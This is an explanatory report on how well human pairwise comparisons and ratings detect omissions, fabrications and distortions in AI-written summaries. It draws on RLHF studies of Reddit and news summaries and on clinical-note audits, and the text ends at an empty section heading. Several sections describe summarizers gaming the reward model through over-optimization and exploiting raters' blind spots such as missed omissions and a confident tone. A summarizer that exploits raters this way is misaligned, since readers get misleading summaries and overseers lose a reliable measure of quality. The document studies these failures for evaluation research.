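# Whether Human Pairwise Comparisons Detect Omissions and Distortions in Summaries

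## What a pairwise comparison can and cannot show about errors

In a pairwise comparison, a person judges which of two summaries of the same source is better, either overall or on a named quality such as accuracy. The source might be a news article, a hospital record or a court opinion. Developers of AI summarizers collect large numbers of these judgments to rank summarizers by how often their summaries are judged better, and to train summarizers to write summaries that people prefer.

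Most people read a summary to avoid reading the source, so they have difficulty catching the summary's errors. Raters who compare summaries are supposed to catch those errors for them. Whether they do has to be tested, and the results may differ between lay raters, who have no professional training in the source's subject, and expert raters such as physicians or lawyers. But the form of the task itself limits what a comparison can show about errors, because a choice between two summaries reveals very little about why the rater made it.

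### How raters compare summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI describe a typical procedure. For each of many Reddit posts, they generated several summaries and sent pairs of them to hired labelers. The labelers first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they took each one to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the post might have missed. They then compared the two summaries against the post and marked, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one was better. Most pairs went to a single labeler. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers often collect graded answers like these but keep only which summary was preferred, so a slight preference and a strong one count equally in training.

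The labelers had to combine their judgments of several qualities into one answer. Their instructions listed essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, in that order, and told them to generally give more weight to the qualities nearer the top. They were therefore generally supposed to give accuracy less weight than essence and clarity.

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, note that a rater can judge coherence or repetition from the summary alone, but needs the source to judge content or overall quality. They also surveyed 95 human evaluations of summarizers from 2017 to 2019, of which 14 used pairwise comparisons and 43 used rating scales. Sixty-five assessed content in some form, and only eight assessed faithfulness, the degree to which the source supports everything in the summary.

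Raters who are given the source may not use it. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) reports an experiment in which crowdworkers scored 12 systems' summaries of 100 news articles. In one task they scored how much they liked each summary without seeing the article. In another they had the article and scored how well the summary covered its important points. The systems' average scores in the two tasks correlated at 0.926, where 1 is a perfect match, and both rose steeply with summary length. In a smaller check on four workers, their scores with the article agreed more closely with their own scores without it (0.404) than with other workers' scores with it (0.188).

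The scores workers gave when they had the article had almost no correlation (−0.09) with a length-adjusted count of how many facts from a human-written reference summary each system had included. This is evidence against the explanation that the summaries workers liked were also more complete. However, the reference summaries may have been poor guides to what mattered, and the workers rated summaries rather than choosing between them, as they would in a pairwise comparison. Still, many workers seem to have judged the summary itself and consulted the article only lightly.

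### From choices to scores

To rank or train summarizers, developers turn the choices into numbers, usually with the Bradley-Terry model. The model gives each summary a single score, and the chance that a summary wins depends only on how far its score exceeds its rival's. Writing s(A) and s(B) for the scores of summaries A and B:

P(B beats A) = exp(s(B)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(B) − s(A))))

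When two summaries have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring summary a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these chances, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

The same formula can be used to estimate scores from choices. If B wins a share p of a large number of choices, the best-fitting score difference is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is positive when B wins more than half and negative when it wins less. A reward model is a language model that developers train to produce such scores for summaries no rater has seen. Training reduces the average of −log P(chosen beats rejected), which raises the chosen summary's score relative to the rejected one's. Developers then train a summarizer to produce output that scores well, and the result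 is a preference-trained summarizer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains one from the chosen and rejected outputs without a separate reward model.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model: a single number captures quality, preferences are never circular, and it does not matter which rater judged which pair. These assumptions often fail in practice. For errors in summaries, the first is the most troublesome because it puts readability and a missing drug warning on the same scale, so good readability can offset the missing warning.

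### Four kinds of error

An invented discharge note, the record a hospital writes when a patient goes home, can illustrate the errors at issue:

> Mrs. K., 71, came in with pneumonia and improved on antibiotics. On day 2 her kidney function fell, possibly from dehydration. We stopped her blood pressure tablet, lisinopril. She should not restart it before a blood test next week. The chest X-ray also showed a small spot on the left lung, probably a scar. She is due a repeat scan in six weeks. She went home on day 5.

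An omission is a fact in the source that the reader needs but the summary leaves out. If the summary doesn't mention that Mrs. K. should stay off lisinopril, her family doctor may renew the prescription. Leaving out the day she went home would hardly count as an omission.

A fabrication is a statement that the source does not support, such as "She will see a kidney specialist in March." Many papers call this a hallucination.

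A distortion changes what the source says, such as how severe or certain a finding is, or what caused it. "Lisinopril caused kidney failure" gets the cause and the severity wrong. "The spot is a scar" leaves out the word "probably", and that uncertainty is the reason for the repeat scan.

Misplaced emphasis is harder to pinpoint. Suppose the summary spends five sentences on Mrs. K.'s good recovery from pneumonia and puts the tablet and the scan into a final clause headed "other". Each statement is true and nothing important is missing, but the reader is left thinking the stay was routine. Fabrications and distortions lower a summary's faithfulness, and omissions lower its coverage, the share of the source's important facts that it contains. Misplaced emphasis can occur without lowering either measure.

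Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report real error rates in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, based on what they believe was the largest manual review of AI-written clinical notes at the time. They ran 18 experiments, each with 25 consultation transcripts, most from a public set of mock primary care visits. Two doctors checked each of the resulting 450 notes. They marked a note sentence as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and a transcript sentence as an omission if it was clinically relevant and missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

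The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and found that the notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). These percentages have different denominators, so their ratio means little. Counts per note, which are easier to compare, averaged about 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted ones. The paper stresses that hallucinations were more often major (44%) than omissions were (16.7%). But there were 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, so a reader of these notes was over three times as likely to encounter a major omission as a major hallucination.

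Asgari and colleagues sort hallucinations into four types. Fabrications made up 43%. Another 40% were distortions in the sense used here, with 30% negating a relevant fact and 10% guessing at a cause. The other 17% mixed up unrelated topics. The scheme has no category for misplaced emphasis, which reviewers who work sentence by sentence would struggle to record.

The results are for particular systems. The model was a June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, now several generations old, and one of the 18 experiments assessed notes written by clinicians. Prompts made a large difference even with the same model. Over 25 notes, one set-up produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions, while another produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the baseline prompts.

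### Why an error may leave the choice unchanged

The most obvious reason a comparison can fail to reflect an error is that the rater misses it. Omissions are easy to miss because nothing in the summary looks wrong, and the rater has to remember or search the source to find them. Pairing helps somewhat, because the rater may notice the missing fact in the other summary.

Alternatively, the rater may notice the error but value other qualities more. A labeler following the OpenAI instructions could see a small inaccuracy in the clearer of two summaries and still choose that summary in good conscience. A physician might reasonably forgive a missing detail in a note that is much quicker to read.

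When both summaries contain the same error, even a perfect rater who cares only about that error cannot report it by choosing between them. If omitting the lisinopril warning lowers each summary's score by two points, the difference between the scores does not change. Lambert makes the general point that the chosen answer is often only the better of those offered, and that all of them may be wrong. Two summaries from one model are especially likely to contain the same errors. Forced choices also become noisier when summaries do not differ on the quality being judged. Steen and Markert found that raters who ranked summaries agreed more than raters who scored them when judging coherence, but less when judging repetition, which most of the summaries avoided. They suspect that ranking nearly equal summaries without allowing ties is partly arbitrary.

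A small model shows how missed errors turn into scores. Let summary A read better but leave out the lisinopril warning, and let summary B be plainer and include it. A rater notices the omission with probability d and then picks B. A rater who does not notice picks A with probability q. A therefore wins only when the rater both misses the omission and prefers A's prose:

P(B wins) = 1 − (1 − d) × q

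The table below shows the results for different values of d when q is 0.7. The score difference is what the Bradley-Terry model would fit to many choices on this pair, and the last two columns assume that raters judge independently.

| Chance of noticing (d) | B wins one choice | Learned score, B minus A | B wins majority of 3 | B wins majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | −0.85 | 22% | 8% |
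| 0.1 | 37% | −0.53 | 31% | 18% |
| 0.286 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 58% | +0.32 | 62% | 71% |

B wins most choices only if d is above 1 − 1/(2q), which is about 0.29 when q is 0.7. The threshold rises with the appeal of the flawed summary, reaching 0.44 when q is 0.9. Below the threshold, the learned score has the wrong sign, so training a summarizer on it favors the summary without the warning.

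Adding more raters of the same kind does not fix this. A majority vote amplifies whatever tendency the individual raters have, so at d = 0.1 a panel of eleven picks the complete summary less often than one rater does. Voting helps when individuals lean the right way. Stiennon and colleagues found that the most common answer of three labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one labeler. Three independent labelers, each with a 72% chance of agreeing on every pair, would have reached about 81%. This shortfall would be expected if, on some pairs, most labelers leaned the wrong way.

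Panels detect errors far more reliably when their members report them as well as vote. At d = 0.1, the chance that at least one of eleven independent raters notices the missing warning is 69%. Voting alone loses that information, because the vote of a rater who noticed the omission counts the same as the vote of a rater who missed it.

A reward model learns from many different pairs, so it can partly separate good prose from missing facts. When both summaries read equally well (q = 0.5), raters choose B 55% of the time even at d = 0.1, so the data do contain a signal in favor of the complete summary. But the signal is weak. Including the warning gives B a score advantage of 0.20, while better prose gives A an advantage of 0.85 among raters who miss the omission. Collecting more comparisons would make the estimate of 0.20 more precise but would not make the advantage larger.

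In the model so far, everyone who notices the omission picks B. If only a share w of them do, B's chance of winning is d × w + (1 − d) × (1 − q). With q still at 0.7, B wins 37% of choices if a tenth of raters notice and all of them pick B, but also if half notice and 44% of those pick B. We can't distinguish these cases from the choices alone, yet they call for different remedies. In the first case, raters need help seeing the error, while in the second they need different instructions, or the developers need to accept that the raters had good reason to pick A. If fewer than half of those who notice pick B, and A reads better, B can't win a majority however many raters notice.

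### How researchers measure detection

Separating these cases requires a detection rate, which is the share of the errors present that a rater or group of raters reports. This rate is hard to calculate because someone has to know how many errors were present.

One solution is to plant errors so that the total is known. If an experimenter inserts ten errors and raters report four, the detection rate is 40%. Planting also works in a pairwise comparison. Some raters see the pair with the error, and others see the same pair after the experimenter has repaired it. In the example, B would win 30% of choices against the repaired A and 37% against the flawed one, so the omission would raise B's share by seven percentage points. The experimenter would still need to ask raters what they noticed, to separate how often they noticed the omission from how much weight they gave it.

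Planted errors may differ from the ones summarizers make on their own. *FLAWS* (2025) built a test set by having AI models insert errors into scientific papers, then filtered those errors in several stages. Each stage removed some types of error more than others, which changed the mix. A detection rate on planted errors applies to the mix that was tested and may not apply to another, since a rater who is good at spotting a wrong dose may be poor at noticing that a summary has dropped the word "probably".

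Another solution is an adjudicated list, as in the study by Asgari and colleagues. Several reviewers mark the errors that occur naturally, someone senior settles the disputes, and the resulting list is treated as the full set of errors. This keeps the errors realistic, but the list leaves out any error that every reviewer missed, which makes detection rates too high. Such gaps may be large. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers checked passages that AI models had marked as errors in tasks other than summarization. The correct markings had only 24% strict overlap with what human annotators had marked, and the researchers judged just 45.3% of a sample of the human markings to be correct. Lists without adjudication can thus both miss real errors and include false ones. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked similar numbers of errors in the same summaries, 176 and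 154, but largely in different passages.

The low overlap between reviewers can be used to estimate the total number of errors. The mathematician George Pólya proposed this method for proofreading in 1975, and *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) derives it and proves that it works. Suppose a text contains e errors, and one reviewer finds a share p of them and another finds a share r. They report about a = pe and b = re errors. If they work independently, about c = pre errors appear on both lists, so ab/c is approximately e. If one physician finds 12 errors in a batch of summaries and another finds 10, with 6 in common, the estimate is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 errors, of which the two together found 16. Their estimated detection rates are 60% and 50%.

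Klazar's theorem bounds how often the estimate is far from the true number of errors, but the bound gives no guarantee for texts with fewer than 58 errors. The formula may do better in practice, but a researcher would want to pool many summaries before relying on it. The formula also requires both lists to contain only real errors. The same false alarm seldom appears on both lists, so false alarms increase a and b without adding much to c, which makes the estimated total too high.

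Independence, the harder condition, means that one searcher's finding an item does not change the other's chance of finding it (*Estimating Omissions from Searches*, 2012). Two physicians who never speak to each other can still violate this condition, because some errors are easier to see than others. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how many cases of a disease their registers miss. Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016) explain in *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* that uneven detectability is enough to make two sources dependent. According to a review of infectious disease registers, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, positive dependence makes the estimated total too low and negative dependence makes it too high. The review recommends using at least three sources, since dependence between two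 sources cannot be detected from those two alone.

The bias can be severe. If there are 10 obvious errors that each reviewer finds 90% of the time and 10 subtle ones that each finds 10% of the time, each reviewer reports about 10 errors, and about 8.2 of them appear on both lists. The formula then estimates 12 errors when there are 20, and puts each reviewer's detection rate at 82% when the true rate is 50%. Nearly all the errors missing from the estimate are subtle ones, which a rater choosing between two summaries is also most likely to miss.

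## The Reddit and news comparisons that trained early summarizers

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how OpenAI researchers first trained summarizers on human judgments, using 60,000 comparisons. The summarizers learned to skip irrelevant opening remarks and copy whole sentences from the source. Labelers thought highly of the results, but the researchers suspected that the summarizers had learned to exploit the labelers' reliance on simple rules of thumb. The researchers themselves considered the summaries fairly poor. In a second attempt, which Stiennon and colleagues described in 2020, OpenAI put far more effort into its work with labelers.

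### Training the labelers

The sources came from Reddit, a discussion site where people often end a long post with their own short summary, called a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). From about three million such posts, Stiennon and colleagues kept 123,169. They chose forums that the general public could follow and dropped posts longer than roughly 400 words (512 tokens, the word fragments that language models process). They also required the posters' summaries to be between 24 and 48 tokens long, or at most about 35 words.

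The researchers recruited labelers through a freelancing platform and two labeling companies. They paid by the hour, so labelers earned nothing extra by rushing. New labelers went through paid training, in which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. The researchers then answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers. OpenAI published the resulting 64,832 comparisons, which other researchers have since reanalyzed.

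On pairs written by one of the baseline summarizers, labelers chose the same summary as a researcher 77% of the time. Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. When researchers discussed a pair, their agreement rose to about 95%, perhaps because one of them had at first overlooked something or weighed it differently.

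High agreement does not imply a high detection rate, because two raters who both miss a fabrication may still agree. Because the researchers selected and trained labelers to match their own judgments, the labelers may also have learned to overlook whatever the researchers overlooked.

### Separate scores for coverage and accuracy

To find out why labelers chose the summaries they did, the researchers also had them score summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. A summary missing at least one important piece of information was supposed to get about a 4 for coverage. Any statement that was not in the post, however small, capped the accuracy score at 5. A 7 for accuracy required no misleading implications, so misplaced emphasis could in principle lower the score too.

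The preference-trained summarizers scored higher on all four scales, especially coverage, than summarizers trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Labelers gave the larger preference-trained model a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the posters' own summaries. Across models, coverage scores correlated closely with overall scores.

Some of this advantage came from length. The preference-trained models wrote longer summaries within the 48-token limit, which left more room for facts. Length explained about a third of the larger preference-trained model's lead over its imitation-trained counterpart. Labelers preferred the larger preference-trained model's summaries to the posters' own about 70% of the time, or about 65% when adjusted for length. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* notes that people trade conciseness against coverage differently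 for different purposes, so whether longer is better depends on the reader.

News articles provide more direct evidence that labelers noticed errors. Labelers gave the first three sentences of an article a higher average score (6.23) than the highlights written for the news site (5.54), which are often used as reference summaries. Surprised by this, the researchers examined 143 cases and found 20 in which the opening sentences scored at least three points higher. In 13 of those 20, the highlights left out a key point of the article, and in 10 they included information absent from the article. The researchers thought the labelers' written explanations made sense.

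These labelers clearly penalized omissions and fabrications, sometimes heavily. But the researchers started with low-scoring highlights and looked for the causes of the low scores. They did not count how many other highlights had similar faults and scored well, so the 20 cases cannot yield a detection rate.

The researchers also ran an experiment similar to a planted-error test. They asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then asked other labelers to choose between the original and edited versions without knowing which was which. They chose the edited version about 84% of the time, with a higher rate when the edit lengthened the summary (89%) than when it shortened it (76%). The edits fixed many kinds of faults, including poor wording, so these percentages are not detection rates for factual errors either.

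One comparison shows how accuracy and coverage can conflict. A bride-to-be, whose mother had left when she was 14, wrote that she was anxious about crying while shopping for a dress with her future mother-in-law. She was also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covered both problems but claimed that she doubted whether to try on dresses at all, which she had not said. The other accurately reported that she feared crying and offending her mother-in-law, but left out the rest. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The researchers picked this example from ten to illustrate the trade-off, so it may not be typical. The four may have missed the inaccuracy, or noticed it and followed their instructions, which generally ranked essence above accuracy.

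### Optimizing the reward model too hard

The reward model learned some of the labelers' sensitivity to detail. When the researchers swapped people's roles in summaries, the larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97% of the time. It also penalized some distortions of degree. In one summary, a labeler corrected "loved" to "liked" in a sentence about what a girl had told the poster, and the score rose by 0.82. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that increase gives the corrected version a 69% chance of being preferred.

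However, the larger reward model exaggerated the labelers' preference for longer summaries. When an improvement made a summary shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. The researchers also added "What should I do?" to posters' own summaries on a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters do not usually want advice. The smaller reward model scored the version with the invented question higher about two-thirds of the time, and the larger one did so about a quarter of the time. The smaller model may have favored the question because most of the training posts were about relationships, and many of those ask for advice.

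Flaws like these matter because a summarizer in training searches for whatever scores well. To limit the search, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here r is the reward model's score for summary y of post x, π is the probability that the summarizer in training writes y, and π₀ is the probability that the summarizer it started from writes y. The penalty is large for summaries that have become much more likely than they were at the start. A smaller β weakens the penalty and lets the summarizer move further from its starting point.

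The researchers trained several summarizers with different values of β against an earlier version of the reward model. Labelers then compared the results with the posters' own summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the reward model predicted further improvement, but labelers liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with their preferences. One heavily optimized summary, of a post by someone who wanted to learn gymnastics, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Summaries of complaints about a co-worker, a roommate and a landlord all mentioned a "reasonable compromise offer".

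Labelers could hardly miss text this bad, so the researchers could see the decline. If a summarizer instead exploited an error that labelers also overlook, such as leaving out a fact whose absence isn't obvious, the same test would show continued improvement.

### What distinguished the winning summaries

In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) analyzed 5,000 of the published Reddit comparisons. They used GPT-4 to break each summary into short factual statements, check each statement against the post, and judge whether the summary was fluent, clear and similar to the post in style and purpose. They also measured each summary's length and how much wording it shared with the post. The result was a list of features for each summary, such as "no unsupported facts" or "long".

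To rank the features, they counted wins between them. If summary A beat summary B, each feature found only in A got a win over each feature found only in B. A Bradley-Terry model then estimated each feature's strength from these wins. They repeated the analysis on pairs they constructed from the overall-quality scores, including 1,254 pairs of news summaries. The table gives selected strengths, multiplied by 1,000. These can be compared within a column but not between columns.

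| Feature of the summary | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Same purpose as the source | 74 | 75 |
| Clear and unambiguous | 59 | 55 |
| Shares much wording with the source | 40 | 75 |
| No unsupported facts | 38 | 30 |
| In the longest quarter, by characters | 34 | 88 |
| Two unsupported facts | 14 | 10 |
| In the shortest quarter, by characters | 14 | 5 |
| Shares very little wording with the source | 13 | 7 |
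| More than two unsupported facts | 7 | 6 |

Having more than two unsupported facts ranked last among the features in the Reddit comparisons. The model gives "no unsupported facts" an 85% chance of beating it in a direct contest. So fabrications counted against a summary, at least when there were several. But sharing the post's purpose and being clear ranked above having no unsupported facts, as did length among news summaries.

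A single unsupported fact was not among the ten strongest or ten weakest features, and Hu and colleagues conclude that such features generally make little difference. Measurement error may partly explain this result. In a manual check, GPT-4 was 89% accurate at detecting unsupported facts. If it wrongly flagged 11% of accurate statements, it would flag at least one in about half of error-free summaries with six statements, so many summaries in the "one unsupported fact" group might contain none.

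The analysis provides less evidence about omissions. Its coverage measure counts shared wording, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not capture whether the shared content is important. A summary of Mrs. K.'s discharge note could reuse most of the note's wording and still leave out the warning about lisinopril. The low strength of "shares very little wording" shows that such summaries tended to lose, but not that raters noticed a particular missing fact.

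The strengths also don't show what caused a choice. In one of the paper's examples, a single decision between two summaries counts as 56 separate feature wins, regardless of what the labeler was thinking about. Good features also tend to occur together. Summaries with clear language usually had fewer unsupported facts, so the strength of each feature may partly reflect the effect of the other.

In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) found that the choice of comparisons changes what a reward model learns. They trained reward models on sets of 2,000 OpenAI comparisons and measured how closely the models' scores matched expert ratings of news summaries. A model trained on the pairs with the highest agreement among labelers had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the experts' ratings of factual consistency. A model trained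 on pairs with a range of agreement levels had a correlation of 0.35, although it was the best at predicting labelers' choices on new pairs. A simple count of word pairs shared with a reference summary correlated at 0.59.

The scores of the model trained on mixed pairs more closely tracked whether summaries selected important content (0.74, compared with 0.51). This may be because pairs on which everyone agrees often include a glaring factual error, while closer choices depend on other qualities. With so few models, chance may account for part of the gap. Still, the model that best predicted choices was a poor guide to factual consistency, so predictive accuracy alone is not enough to judge a reward model.

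### Ratings with and without a list of facts

The crowdworkers in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* gave similar scores with and without the article. They also used a method that depends less on personal taste. The researchers divided human-written reference summaries into short facts, such as "Oscar is Brazilian," and the workers decided only whether a summary contained each one. The summary's score was the share of those facts it contained.

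Workers agreed much more under this method. Their agreement was 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.22 when they had the article and scored how well summaries covered its key points, and 0.35 when they rated how much they liked summaries without seeing the article.

The two methods also favored different summarizers. Workers with the article gave the highest average score, 3.76 out of 5, to GPT-3, a general-purpose OpenAI model. They gave 3.49 to BRIO, a specialized news summarizer. But GPT-3's summaries contained 27% of the listed facts, compared with 43% for BRIO's. Length cannot explain the whole preference. Summaries from BART, another specialized system, were as long as GPT-3's on average and contained 37% of the facts, but scored 3.52. Without the article, workers again liked GPT-3's summaries best. OpenAI had trained this version of GPT-3 partly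 on outputs that people had rated highly, and the researchers warn that such models may fit general tastes too closely.

The fact lists are a questionable standard, however. One article described a collision between Oscar, a Chelsea footballer, and Arsenal's goalkeeper. BRIO's summary contained 77% of the listed facts and GPT-3's only 33%, but workers who had the article scored GPT-3's higher (4.00 to 3.33). GPT-3 reported that television pundits thought the collision deserved a penalty, which the list left out even though it included Oscar's nationality. A sensible reader might well prefer GPT-3's selection.

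The lists also came from the same collection of news highlights in which Stiennon and colleagues found missing key points and unsupported statements. *QAPyramid* (2024) adds that people who write such lists divide the content differently, because the unit has no systematic definition. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* partly answers this by noting that every summary of an article is checked against the same list, so these differences should not favor any one system. However, using the same list does not help if it omits important content.

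The evidence for prior taste comes from comparing scores given with and without the article, so it does not depend on the lists. But the near-perfect correlation was between systems' average scores. For individual summaries, the correlation was 0.53, which leaves more room for the article to have made a difference. The scorers were also crowdworkers, who had far less coaching than OpenAI's labelers.

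Even experienced raters differ in how they check summaries. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) reports on six raters at Google who had judged summaries for at least six months and received a daily wage regardless of output. The raters chose the best of five summaries for each of 500 web articles. They then judged another 500 sets with a new tool that highlighted every occurrence of a selected word in the article and the summaries. The researchers had hoped the tool would raise agreement, but average agreement beyond chance fell from 0.59 to 0.46. The tool itself may not have caused the drop, because the raters were new to it and now had to rank several summaries instead of choosing one. Agreement recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 sets.

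All six raters said the highlighting was useful, yet one never used it and another highlighted 509 words. Gooding and colleagues suspect that some raters felt they should praise the tool to keep their jobs. About 64% of the highlighted words were nouns. Searching the source for nouns can help a rater check whether it mentions a person or a drug, but would not reveal that a summary had dropped the word "probably".

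### Everyday posts and news as a test for records and judgments

In OpenAI's studies, lay raters who received training, hourly pay and regular feedback rewarded coverage and marked down unsupported statements often enough to improve the summarizers. But the source texts made this unusually easy. Stiennon and colleagues remarked that an inaccurate news summary is easy to notice because one only has to read the article.

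A rater can keep a 400-word post in mind while judging a 35-word summary, but omissions become harder to notice as the source gets longer. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, the consultation transcripts averaged about 110 sentences and the notes about 29. Many hospital records and court judgments are longer than those transcripts.

The sources also required little specialist knowledge. About two-thirds of the Reddit posts concerned relationships, and most adults can tell what matters in a quarrel with a roommate. Forums for legal and medical questions supplied only 1.7% and 0.2% of the posts, and these were people's questions about their own problems, not court judgments or clinical records. News articles usually put the main points first, which helps explain why their opening sentences made good summaries. In Mrs. K.'s note, the instruction not to restart lisinopril comes in the middle,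 and a rater will see its omission as serious only if they know why the instruction matters.

Omissions can also do more harm in medical summaries. A summary missing one important piece of information could still get a middling score on OpenAI's coverage scale, which is reasonable for a post about dress shopping. But when a doctor relies on a summary, one missing instruction can matter more to the patient than everything the summary gets right.

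## Lay raters asked to find factual errors

OpenAI's labelers chose between summaries, and other researchers later worked out from those choices which errors made the labelers less likely to choose a summary. A more direct method is to ask lay raters whether a text contains an error, then have someone check the text more carefully. The gap between the two counts roughly shows how much the raters missed.

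### Marking errors and scoring quality

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, recruited two groups of crowdworkers to judge the same 900 texts. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, most written by AI models and the rest by people. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The other group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as repetition, irrelevance or refusing a reasonable request.

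Of the ten error types, factuality and inconsistency matter most here. A factuality error is a statement that is false in the real world, and workers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. An inconsistency misrepresents something in the prompt, which for a summary includes the source article. Inconsistency is closer to unfaithfulness, but workers might not mark either error if a summary added a true fact from outside the article.

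To estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score, the researchers fitted a regression:

predicted score = b − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀)

Here b is the predicted score of a text with no marked errors, e₁ is 1 if the second group marked the first kind of error and 0 if not, and w₁ is the number of points that error takes off the prediction. The researchers used a lasso regression, which shrinks all the weights and sets the least useful ones to zero.

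Six of the ten kinds of error received a weight above zero. Refusal had the largest weight, while factuality and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The four kinds with no weight were the rarest, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

The lasso's shrinkage does not explain why factuality ranked so far below refusal. The usual version of the lasso, with the setting the researchers chose, shrinks the weight of an error found in a share p of texts by about 0.01/(p(1 − p)) points if the error occurs independently of the others. Workers marked factual errors in about 6% of texts and refusals in about 2%, so the method would take roughly 0.2 points off the weight of a factual error and 0.5 off that of a refusal, which understates refusal's lead.

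As with choices, we can't tell from a low weight whether scorers missed factual errors or noticed and forgave them. Mistakes by the error-marking group also reduce the weight. Suppose 20% of texts contain a factual error, and the group marks 4% of texts but is wrong about half of those. Then 50% of marked texts and 19% of unmarked ones contain an error, so the difference in average score between the two groups of texts would be less than a third of an error's true effect.

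There is some evidence that scorers were not looking for errors. The workers who marked errors also gave overall scores afterwards, and their scores followed the error marks more closely than the other group's scores did. Hosking and colleagues conclude that checking for specific errors changes how people judge overall quality. However, these workers' marks and scores came from the same person, so they would tend to agree even without such an effect.

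The workers' error marks partly reflected their general impressions of the responses. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a response that a model had written to a different prompt. Workers scored these responses below the other response over 97% of the time, so most were paying attention. But they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though answering the wrong question does not make a text less true.

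### How a confident tone hides errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to respond in either a cautious, uncertain tone or an authoritative, persuasive one. Crowdworkers then marked errors as before. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 responses themselves for each kind of error. The table shows the percentage of responses marked as containing an error, excluding refusals.

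| Tone requested | Factuality, crowdworkers | Factuality, authors | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

In responses written without any instruction on tone, workers marked factual errors about a fifth as often as the authors did. In responses written in an assertive tone, they marked them about a tenth as often. For inconsistencies, the ratio fell from a third to about an eighth. Workers also marked more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the authors found fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims.

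These shares only approximate detection rates. The crowdworkers' percentages cover more responses than the authors checked, and some of the workers' marks may have been false alarms, in which case they caught even fewer real errors. But each percentage combines several raters' judgments. If four raters each noticed an error 30% of the time, taking the majority answer and counting ties as half would record only about 22% of the errors. Individual workers may therefore have noticed more errors than the table shows.

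The authors' percentages also come from small samples. The 300 responses covered five sets of instructions, or about 60 each, so 20.3% is about 12 responses with factual errors and 24.6% is about 14. That difference could easily be due to chance. The gap between workers and authors is much harder to explain by chance, since a plausible range for the 20.3% is about 12% to 32%, well above the workers' 4.3%. However, the authors knew what they were testing and describe their own marks as not strictly unbiased.

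Raters also tended to give more assertive responses higher overall quality scores. The correlation was 0.68, with assertiveness rated by a third group of workers. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, because good responses may also sound more confident. The instructions on tone provide somewhat better evidence. Responses written under the assertive instruction scored slightly higher than ordinary ones, and those written under the cautious instruction scored lowest. But the instructions changed the content as well as the tone, and the cautious one raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

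If a confident tone has both effects, it makes a flawed summary harder to beat in a pairwise comparison. In the simple model described earlier, more raters would have to notice the flaw for the complete summary to win most choices, and fewer would notice it. Some distortions themselves make a summary sound more confident, such as dropping "probably" from "probably a scar" in Mrs. K.'s note.

Training on human feedback may strengthen this tendency. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with a reward model, was more assertive than the other models in the experiment at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways.

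The published rates combine three tasks, only one of which was summarization. Checking a product description against the real world is different from checking a summary against an article. Workers saw two responses at a time but scored each separately, so the experiment did not record which one they would have chosen.

### Choosing between answers with planted errors

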